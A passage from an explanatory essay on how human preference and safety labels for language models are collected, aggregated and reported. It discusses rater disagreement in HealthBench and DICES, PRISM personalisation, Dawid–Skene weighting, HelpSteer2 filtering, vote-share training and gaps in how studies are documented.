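Some of this disagreement comes from how close the work was in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Graders also considered style and layout, not only correctness. Two accountants could spot the same error in a spreadsheet and still disagree about whether it outweighed a much clearer layout.

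OpenAI developed HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page. Physicians judged whether a model's answer met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite the benchmark's own figure of 55–75% agreement between physicians and reanalyse 60,896 of the judgments.

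Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. That may sound low, but they judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, kappa is about 0.38. (The original range presumably comes from a different way of counting agreement.)

The obvious explanation would be that some physicians are stricter than others, but this accounted for very little:

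| Source of variation in the judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The last row combines disagreement specific to each case with real differences in quality that every physician would notice, so Borgohain and Mariathas overstate disagreement by attributing the whole row to it. Going by how often physicians disagreed, I estimate that disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation. The conclusion about strictness still holds. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so better screening would have barely reduced disagreement.

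Missing information mattered more. If the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Cases where medical knowledge itself is uncertain had no more disagreement than others. Physicians may well agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unsettled, but if a question doesn't give the patient's age, each physician may imagine a different patient. Adding the missing details would be an easy improvement, though this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

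The same is true outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the expected diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% for borderline cases. A single expert's label is therefore weak evidence of what the profession would say, especially about a close case. It can still be much better than a layperson's. Ten people without medical training might all approve a clearly written answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and their agreement would be less useful than a disagreement between two doctors.

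### Do demographic groups give different labels?

To compare groups fairly, researchers need people from each group to judge the same items. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of age and ethnicity. They all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The form had 16 safety questions, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

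The company's own safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a stricter policy rather than noticing more.

The results for demographic groups are less clear and depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with each other the most by a measure that corrects for chance. By two measures of how far votes concentrate on one answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. Votes also concentrate when a group calls nearly everything safe, so the two kinds of measure can diverge. These results concern agreement within each group, so they don't show which group found more conversations unsafe. The groups were also small,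 with 13 to 25 people each. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others for how people judge safety.

Quality checks can also change the mix of raters. The researchers removed 19 people, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. None of the Latine raters were removed, compared with between 17% and 21% of the raters in each of the other ethnic groups. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. But a rule against giving every conversation the same label would exclude raters who sincerely found nothing unsafe as well as careless ones.

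### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

Aroyo and colleagues argue that developers should keep differences between raters' judgments as information. What counts as unsafe depends partly on people's backgrounds, and a single "correct" label hides who would object to a reply. Ouyang and colleagues say it might be right to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Developers can't do that if the dataset stores only the majority's label.

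Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, are more inclined to attribute low agreement to faults in the design, such as vague guidelines or unsuitable raters. They repeat an example from earlier work in which workers must say whether a picture contains a dog. People with the same values may disagree about a picture of a wolf, or one where only a tail is visible. Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers have experts test the guidelines independently, then revise them until agreement is reasonable. The resulting labels are easier to reproduce, which suits the prescriptive tasks that Röttger and colleagues describe.

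Each approach can fail in a way that the other would help catch. Researchers who keep revising guidelines and retraining raters until the raters agree may just be teaching them the researchers' opinion. If researchers instead keep every difference, they may mistake carelessness for a point of view, and Aroyo and colleagues accept that they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from error.

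Clarifying the question and asking the same people again can help show why they disagreed. If the disagreement disappears once the guidelines say whether a wolf counts as a dog, it was about the wording. If people stay on the same sides, they probably hold different views. Karpinska and colleagues did something similar when two of the teachers returned to the stories they had disagreed about most. In about 20% of cases, a teacher disagreed with their own earlier score. After discussion, the two reached a consensus on about 80% of the stories. The remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

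Grammar and relevance have widely shared standards, though. I expect raters to agree much less on whether a joke is offensive, so the case for keeping their differences is stronger there. When the question is whether a dose is safe, I see little reason for a developer to want anything other than qualified people applying one standard. In either case, storing each rater's judgment takes little effort and lets the developer decide later whether to keep the differences.

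### Fifteen hundred people, two years apart

If people want very different things, a model tuned to each person should do much better than one trained on everyone's preferences together. Kirk and colleagues tested this by returning to the participants in PRISM.

The original study recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in 2023. The US and UK samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Thirty-three separate studies in different countries covered the rest of the world. Participants described in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave, then wrote prompts and rated replies from up to four models. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking, but far broader than most.

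The 530 people who returned for PRISM-X in 2025 came from 52 countries and didn't know which of the four models was which. The researchers based all four on Meta's Llama models, and trained two of them on the original PRISM ratings:

| Model | How often people chose its first reply | Later rating, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
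| Tuned on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Standard model with a description of the user | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Individual tuning scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than tuning on pooled ratings, so three-quarters of the gain from individual tuning didn't depend on knowing who the user was. When people ranked the models after full conversations, their rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the two. They said they would pay 43 cents more a week for the individually tuned model than for the standard one, and 33 cents more for the one tuned on pooled ratings.

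People may still want quite different things. The tuned models were small, and the researchers had a limited number of ratings from each person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to people indirectly, because users with different preferences tend to ask about different things. If religious users mostly ask about faith, for example, the model can learn to answer those questions in a way they like without any other information about them. Only about a third of the original participants came back, and they may not be typical of the rest.

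People's stated wishes seemed stable over the two years. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, this is a fairly easy test, since agreeing with your own words takes less effort than writing them again. Nearly half also made small edits when given the chance.

### Can a model stand in for the rater?

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate the participants in PRISM-X, giving it each person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and wishes. GPT-4o ranked the models based on either that person's conversations or its own.

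The researchers compared each simulated ranking with the real person's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. For a realistic upper limit, they compared each person's ranking with the order implied by the same person's ratings:

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
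| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random order | 0 | 25% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs of models in the same order as the person did, where guessing would give 50%. The person's own two judgments agreed on about 79% of pairs. Participants gave both judgments in the same sitting, so their consistency over several days would probably be lower. Even so, GPT-4o predicted a particular person's choices poorly.

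GPT-4o did much better at predicting the overall result. The models' strengths estimated from simulated rankings correlated with those from human rankings at 0.98 or more, though this is less impressive with only four models. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, it also reversed the top two models, which would have changed the answer to the study's main question about individual tuning.

Simulated participants also brought up different subjects. They tended to raise general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised certain sensitive topics, such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore never see how people react to a model's answers on those topics. GPT-4o was already old by the time of the study, and newer simulation methods may well be more accurate.

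### Raters who ask a chatbot

Developers can also collect a model's judgments without intending to. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that crowd workers widely used language models for tasks that involved producing text. Choosing between two answers requires no writing, so workers have less reason to use a chatbot, but the temptation grows when the answers are long or the form asks for a written explanation.

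The number of raters who now hand their rating tasks to a model is uncertain, but people who take part in paid studies have become much more familiar with chatbots. Among returning participants in PRISM-X, daily use rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. These figures cover ordinary use, not use for rating tasks.

The usual quality checks might remove honest raters who write badly and keep raters who never read the answers. In 2021, Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of participants, for reasons such as vague explanations or text copied from the task. A rater can now use a chatbot to write a specific and sensible explanation in seconds.

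Even a modest amount of this copying would distort tests of LLM judges. Suppose a judge matches genuine human choices 65% of the time, and 30% of raters secretly copy their choices from the same model. The judge will then match the "human" labels about 76% of the time, because nearly a third of the comparisons are between the model and itself.

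## How do several judgments become one label?

When several people judge the same pair of answers, researchers need a rule for turning their judgments into a label. Suppose three raters use a scale from −3 to +3, where negative numbers mean that the first answer is better. Two enter −1 ("slightly better") and the third enters +1. The record depends on the rule:

| Rule | Record |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The first answer wins |
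| Average, rounded to a whole number | 0, so there is no winner |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | None |
| Weight each vote by the rater's estimated accuracy | Either answer, depending on who chose it |
| Ask an expert | The expert's choice |
| Let the raters discuss it | Whatever they settle on |
| Store all the judgments | Two votes to one for the first answer |

When two of three raters agree, the best rule for combining the judgments depends on why the third rater disagreed. A majority vote corrects the mistake if that rater misread an answer, but it hides a real difference in taste if the rater wanted a shorter answer than the other two did.

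### Votes and averages

A majority vote ignores how strongly raters prefer one answer. If the third rater had entered +3, the first answer would still win the vote, but the average would be +0.33, slightly in favour of the second. Averaging lets one strong opinion outweigh two weak ones, which is reasonable only if "much better" means roughly the same to everyone.

Keeping the strength of a preference can help in training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model in the usual way and another with each pair weighted by its labelled preference strength, so a 3 counted three times as much as a 1. The weighted model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with a designated better answer, compared with 91.5% for the usual model.

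A majority label also omits how close the vote was. Suppose one answer really is better and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. A 3–0 vote is then right about 93% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one rater. This is a good reason to give split pairs less weight or drop them, provided one answer really is better.

### Estimating which raters are accurate

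The best-known method of weighting raters comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate in compiling patient records even when nobody knows the true answers. The method works in a loop:

1. Guess the right label for every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's votes with those guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
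3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For each possible label t, the third step calculates

how common t is × chance of rater 1's vote if t is right × chance of rater 2's vote if t is right × …

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, suppose the two raters who chose the first answer are right 60% of the time, the third is right 90% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be better at the outset. The first answer gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 and the second gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The second answer therefore has an 80% chance of being better, although it lost the vote.

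Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the label with two votes out of three has only an 11% chance of being right. This is partly because the label is rare, applying to 20% of items. If both labels were equally common, the chance would be about 34%. Preference labels should rarely be so uneven in frequency if researchers randomise the order of the answers.

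The method can also handle some bad raters. Someone who picks the answer on the left 90% of the time, whatever it contains, has no influence on the result, as long as the researchers record votes by screen position. Even a rater who is always wrong is informative, because the method learns to reverse that person's votes. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters are like this, the method can't separate correct labels from errors.

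The method works well when items have true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated votes about product categories, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting, and still led by at least three points when no simulated rater was deliberately misleading. With three raters, a simpler method that gave each rater a single weight did no better than a majority vote. The consensus it used to score the raters was wrong on a fifth of the items, so the weights came out nearly equal.

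Preferences may not have a true label, in which case the method can rate people with a minority taste as inaccurate. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs that differ mainly in length, and six always choose the longer answer while four always choose the shorter. The method first labels the longer answer as right in every pair, then estimates that six raters are always right and four are always wrong. It therefore treats every label as nearly certain, even though the raters' tastes are split 60–40.

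Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to two sets of preference labels. They allowed three possible labels (a win for either answer or a tie) and compared the results with a rule that counted every rater equally:

| Dataset | Ties when all raters count equally | Ties with the Dawid–Skene method |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (10,461 pairs) | 12.3% | 29.0% |
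| HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs) | 11.7% | 31.9% |

The number of ties more than doubled, even though the votes were the same. Huang and colleagues think the equal-weight rule forced a winner on ambiguous pairs. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer.

Their HelpSteer2 result is harder to trust because the dataset has no rater identifiers. The researchers treated the first judgment on every task as if it came from one person, the second as if it came from another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the estimates don't measure any person's accuracy. The method works only if the dataset records who gave each judgment. Even in MultiPref, which has identifiers, most of the raters with very low estimated accuracy had judged only a few pairs.

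### Expert rulings and discussion

An expert's ruling replaces several judgments with one. This method works better for questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, than for questions of taste. To save money, researchers often send the expert only the cases on which raters disagree, but experts also tend to disagree most about such cases, as pathologists did about borderline biopsies.

Discussion can reveal an error that only one rater noticed. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study settled most of their disputed scores this way. But people may also defer to whoever argues most confidently, and the label looks the same in both cases. If researchers store the votes from before the discussion, they can at least see how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

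### How HelpSteer2-Preference filtered its labels

Many projects combine several rules. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair in *HelpSteer2-Preference* on the −3 to +3 scale from the example, with no zero. Raters could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for small differences. Merging the judgments then took several steps:

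| Stage | Tasks removed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | None | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest judgments, and remove tasks where these span more than two points | 10% | 0.843 |
| Average the three, round the result, and leave out zeros | 22% of the rest | 0.878 |

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements, such as −3 against +3, more than small ones. In total, about 30% of tasks were removed, leaving 7,118 pairs.

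The paper's example of a zero is a pair rated −1, −1 and +1. None of these raters said the answers were equally good, and the form didn't offer that option. The researchers asked raters to record slight preferences, then discarded the pairs on which those preferences conflicted. They argue that an average near zero indicates low confidence and that such pairs could add noise to training.

Together, these steps in effect require the three closest judgments to favour the same answer. The scale has no zero, so −1 and +1 are two points apart, and any other two judgments on opposite sides are at least three points apart. The spread rule therefore removes every split except those between −1 and +1. Three judgments that mix −1 and +1 always average to zero after rounding, so those pairs of answers are removed too.

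The spread rule is also more lenient when more people vote. With five raters, at least three must be on the same side, and scores on the same side never differ by more than two points, so the rule can never remove the task. If the raters enter −2, −2, −2, +1 and +2, the researchers keep the three −2s and store −2, a clear preference that doesn't show the 3–2 split.

### What does the rise in kappa show?

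When Wang and colleagues removed outliers, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, though no one had reread the answers or changed their mind. They conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, and take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. The first conclusion is true almost by definition, because they removed judgments for disagreeing and then measured agreement among the rest.

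The same filter would produce high agreement even among raters who never read anything. Suppose three people choose among the six scores at random. All three choose the same side in a quarter of tasks, and the filter keeps only those tasks. The raters' weighted kappa on them is about 0.86 if the step from −1 to +1 counts as two points, and about 0.77 if it counts as one.

The real raters' kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, so they were clearly not guessing. That is the figure to use for how well they agreed, because the later figures describe only the consistency of the judgments that survived filtering. A new rater would probably agree with the surviving labels more often than with the discarded ones, but how much more often is unknown. The researchers could estimate this for tasks with four or five raters by setting aside one person's judgment at random, filtering the others, and checking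 how often the resulting label matches the judgment they set aside.

The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, uses the same basic procedure on a much larger set of tasks. The researchers now remove a whole task if it gets a single vote that neither answer is valid, where previously they discarded only that vote. They also now release the pairs that average to zero, though they still leave them out when training reward models. The reported weighted kappa of 0.890 again comes from filtered data, and the researchers credit it to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering.

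The number of zeros also depends on how willing raters are to give strong scores. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labels for English and coding tasks cluster around −2 and +2, while those for other languages cluster around zero. Different companies supplied the raters for these two groups, and the researchers suspect that one company trained its raters to give stronger judgments. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, making the answers differ less. Whatever the cause, the same rule removes different shares of the two groups from training.

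### What disappears when raters must be unanimous?

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used an explicit unanimity rule. The benchmark tests whether a model with stored user preferences ignores them when it should. Someone may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The label here records whether a stored preference suits the situation, not which of two answers is better.

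Three of the researchers labelled each case independently. All three agreed on 94.3% of cases, and they removed the other 5.7%. This is a small loss, but they had already reduced the list of situations from 49 to 39 by excluding those where the right choice might depend on personal relationships or culture, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. The cases they removed later included unusual formatting styles that some raters found easier to read and others found unsuitable for a formal letter.

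GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences 41% of the time, and this filtering makes those errors hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. But a model could get a perfect score and still handle the letter to a former partner badly. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not fully cover informal or socially delicate situations, which are probably common for people who use such assistants.

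A unanimity rule removes more pairs when the panel is larger. If each person has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer, three raters are unanimous on 52% of pairs and five on only 33%. But a smaller panel is more likely to agree by chance. If the public is evenly divided between two answers, three randomly chosen people will all pick the same one a quarter of the time.

### Are the missing cases just noise?

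The case for filtering is strongest if disagreements are mostly mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked into this by recovering the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which their creators had released only in merged form. They counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters considered one answer significantly better while others considered the other significantly better.

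The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and noted likely reasons for the disagreement. A pair could have more than one:

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the prompts and answers without asking the raters. If a careless rater clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about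 the reasons (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

The table is better evidence that contested pairs are not a random sample. Filtering them out removes many vague requests and many pairs whose responses differ in length or formatting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 352 validation pairs went through the same filter as the training pairs, so a reward model could do well in validation without ever being trained or tested on a pair whose retained judgments conflicted.

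Filtering can still improve training. Huang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on MultiPref and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge:

| Training labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 43.7% |
| Without the pairs raters were least confident about | 45.2% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, without ties | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, with split pairs given less weight | 46.6% |

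Removing the low-confidence pairs did almost as well as estimating every rater's accuracy and needed only one extra question on the form. The method in the last row keeps split pairs but gives them less weight. By the paper's formula, a pair on which three equally reliable raters split two to one counts about 61% as much as a unanimous one. All the gains are fairly small, though, and an LLM judge's verdict can't show whether people in the minority would like the resulting model.

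Researchers can also filter raters instead of pairs, and that too can change the labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for judgments of harm.

### Training on the whole spread

A developer can avoid choosing between keeping and dropping split pairs by training on the share of votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach in classification generally, on the grounds that models already produce a probability for each label and there is no need to train them on a single one. For a reward model, let q be the share of raters who prefer answer A, and P the model's predicted chance that someone will prefer it. The penalty becomes

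−q log(P) − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

The penalty is smallest when P equals q. With the two-to-one vote, training pushes the model towards predicting 67%, a score gap of about 0.69. With a majority label, q is 1 and the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so the model learns the same confidence as it would from a unanimous vote.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two approaches on several datasets. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. A lower Brier score is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. These are some of the results for a small Llama model:

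| Training data | Benchmark | Vote shares: accuracy, Brier score | Majority labels: accuracy, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7%, 0.209 | 75.9%, 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3%, 0.236 | 57.1%, 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4%, 0.169 | 77.7%, 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9%, 0.267 | 60.3%, 0.285 |

Models trained on vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons, usually by a small margin. The widest gap in Brier scores is in the second row, where the model trained on majority labels was so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have scored better.

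An ordinary reward model trained on vote shares doesn't learn which pairs are contested, because a single score for each answer can't distinguish divided opinion from indifference. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap could identify contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual vote.

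They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, described by an average and a spread. These models scored 0.58 to 0.65 at identifying contested pairs, and the best one predicted which answer a rater would choose as accurately as the ordinary models did. That is a real improvement, but they would still miss or wrongly flag many pairs. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similar limit in detecting sexist comments in Arabic. Models trained on vote shares scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher on this kind of measure than a simple method based on word counts.

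Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, a common model sets

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer are enough to solve this problem, one for whether it passes a low standard of quality and one for a high standard. In other words, a few coarse ratings supply what the comparisons lack.

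On MultiPref, adding these labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 73% to 78–82%. However, the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about good answers.

When a panel is small, the share of votes stored for one pair is also only a rough estimate. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the share among five raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) stores five listeners' votes on each recording and accordingly doesn't claim that they reveal the views of a whole population. Over thousands of pairs, these sampling errors can largely cancel out in training.

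A developer can also use disagreement when choosing which answer to show. Zou and colleagues generate several answers and favour those that combine a high average score with a low spread. A simplified version of their rule is

value = average score − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets how much disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose three people would give one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.7. With λ at 0.5, the second wins by 6.4 to 5.3. This protects the person who would have given a 3, but it could also make a model bland, because an answer that some people love and others dislike would often lose to one that nobody minds. In practice, there are rarely several human scores for each new answer, so the researchers estimate the spread with a reward model.

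### What should a test do with contested cases?

Merging votes can also hide differences between LLM judges. Suppose five raters split 5–0 on one pair and 3–2 on another, and two judges are scored against the majority. If each judge misses a different pair, both score 50%, but the one that missed the unanimous pair agreed with three of the ten votes and the other agreed with seven.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that comparing model judges with a single label per item can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. They tested five commercial models at rating toxic comments. The judge that looked best by this usual comparison performed 34% worse than the one they chose with a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer. They attribute such errors partly to forced choices. If a comment could reasonably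 count as toxic or not, people may tend to pick one option and a model the other, even though both would consider either answer reasonable. They therefore suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing contested items from benchmarks that use LLM judges. On MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner for 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that their model predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. For six others, a model asked the user to clarify a vague request, and the judge ruled against that model five times.

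Removing contested prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising a defensible policy, but it would also leave developers with no test of how a model handles vague or sensitive requests. A benchmark could instead report these prompts separately and compare the judge's verdicts with the share of people who chose each answer. If people split 60–40 between complying and refusing, a judge that always favours compliance would lose credit for being too certain, and a model that refused would still get credit for satisfying 40% of people.

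## Why can a weak protocol look sound in the results?

Merging several judgments makes a label more repeatable, whatever the raters were responding to. Suppose each rater independently picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two raters then pick the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the longer answer appears equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. That kappa wouldn't look unusual in a paper, since Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters reached 0.40 when choosing between answers.

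A majority vote of three raters makes the agreement figures look better. The longer answer now wins 90% of these majority votes, so two separate panels agree on about 81% of pairs, with a kappa of about 0.63. With panels of five, kappa rises to about 0.78. But the label still picks the better answer only half the time, which is no better than chance.

Now compare these raters with others who ignore length and pick the better answer 80% of the time:

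| | Raters who follow length | Raters who follow quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% (kappa 0.36) | 68% (kappa 0.36) |
| Two majority votes of three agree | 81% (kappa 0.63) | 81% (kappa 0.63) |
| The majority label picks the better answer | 50% | 90% |

A researcher who sees only the first two rows can't tell which kind of rater they have. Agreement does rule out random clicking, which would give a kappa near 0. Most real raters presumably fall between the two columns. Yang and colleagues, for example, estimated that about two-thirds of the advantage over chance in their lawyers' choices was associated with length.

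### Figures that improve when the labels don't

Filtering raised the reported agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but it can also strengthen a bias. If a researcher in the length example keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree, about 52% of pairs remain, and the longer answer wins 98% of them, compared with 80% of single judgments. Agreement on the remaining pairs is perfect, but the labels reflect length almost entirely.

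A narrow margin of error can also give false confidence. Suppose half of all people always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter one. Model A always writes the longer answer, and three people judge 1,000 pairs each. Three panels in eight will give A a win rate of 67%, and another three in eight will give it 33%. In the remaining quarter, all three people have the same preference, so A wins every comparison or none. The usual margin of error treats the 3,000 judgments as independent and comes to about 2 points either way. Two careful teams could therefore publish opposite results that both look precise, when the true figure is 50%. Adding more pairs would shrink the margin without making either result more accurate, because the error comes from having only three people.

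Using the same protocol to train a model and to test it can make a bias even harder to detect. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the majority labels from the length example. The reward model learns to favour length and correctly predicts 90% of the labels held back for testing. The developer then uses it to train a new model, whose answers are longer than the old model's on every prompt. New raters of the same kind prefer the new model 80% of the time. The developer now has good agreement, an accurate reward model and a large win rate, but the answers are no better.

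A different protocol for the final test might have exposed this. Bansal and colleagues found something similar with formats. A reward model trained on choices had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the results by choosing.

### When a paper says only "human evaluation"

Readers could catch some of these problems if papers described their protocols. The term "human evaluation" would accurately describe both of Chen and colleagues' web-page experiments, even though the pages led by 72 points in one and by less than 10 in the other.

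Many papers leave out such details. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to judge fairly long generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 details that would help a reader to understand or repeat the evaluation. These are some of the results:

| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
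|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About half |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |

More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details, and only five reported more than 13. The most common panel had three raters, and no paper calculated in advance how many items it would need. Together with the 9% in the last row, this suggests that readers often have no margin of error, let alone one that accounts for how few people took part.

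Mei and colleagues counted a detail as present if a paper mentioned it at all, so a vague sentence about instructions counted the same as the full text. But they expected a typical paper to need about 15 or 16 details, since some don't apply to every study. A study's researchers may also have taken a step without reporting it. For example, only 6% of papers described filtering out poor data, and readers can't tell how many of the others did so.

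Reading papers for these details is itself a difficult rating task. On five papers used to check their work, the three contributing readers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper also includes a sample paragraph that uses its own study to show other researchers how to report theirs, and that paragraph gives the same figures as 73% and 0.54. The difference is small and doesn't affect the main finding, but readers can notice it only because the paper reported its agreement figures.

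Howcroft and colleagues made a similar complaint in their 2020 critique, *Twenty years of confusion in human evaluation*, which Mei and colleagues build on. Better documentation matters more now because researchers increasingly use human labels to decide whether they can trust an LLM judge. At EMNLP, a large annual conference, the share of papers on long generated texts that included any human evaluation fell from about 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025, according to Mei and colleagues' automated counts. The share that had people and LLM judges assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025, a less steady trend than their paper suggests. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when researchers used human labels to check an LLM judge.

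### Can anyone repeat the study?

Missing details make it hard to check whether a result would hold up. *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (Calò, Penkert and Mahamood, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Belz and Thomson that, with help from the original authors, researchers could repeat only 5–20% of papers without significant barriers. Another 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues lists the obstacles in its title, "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

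The 5–20% figure is the share of results that are practical to repeat. The rest aren't necessarily wrong, but most can't easily be checked. This helps a weak protocol look sound, because its flaws can't show up in a failed repeat if nobody tries one.

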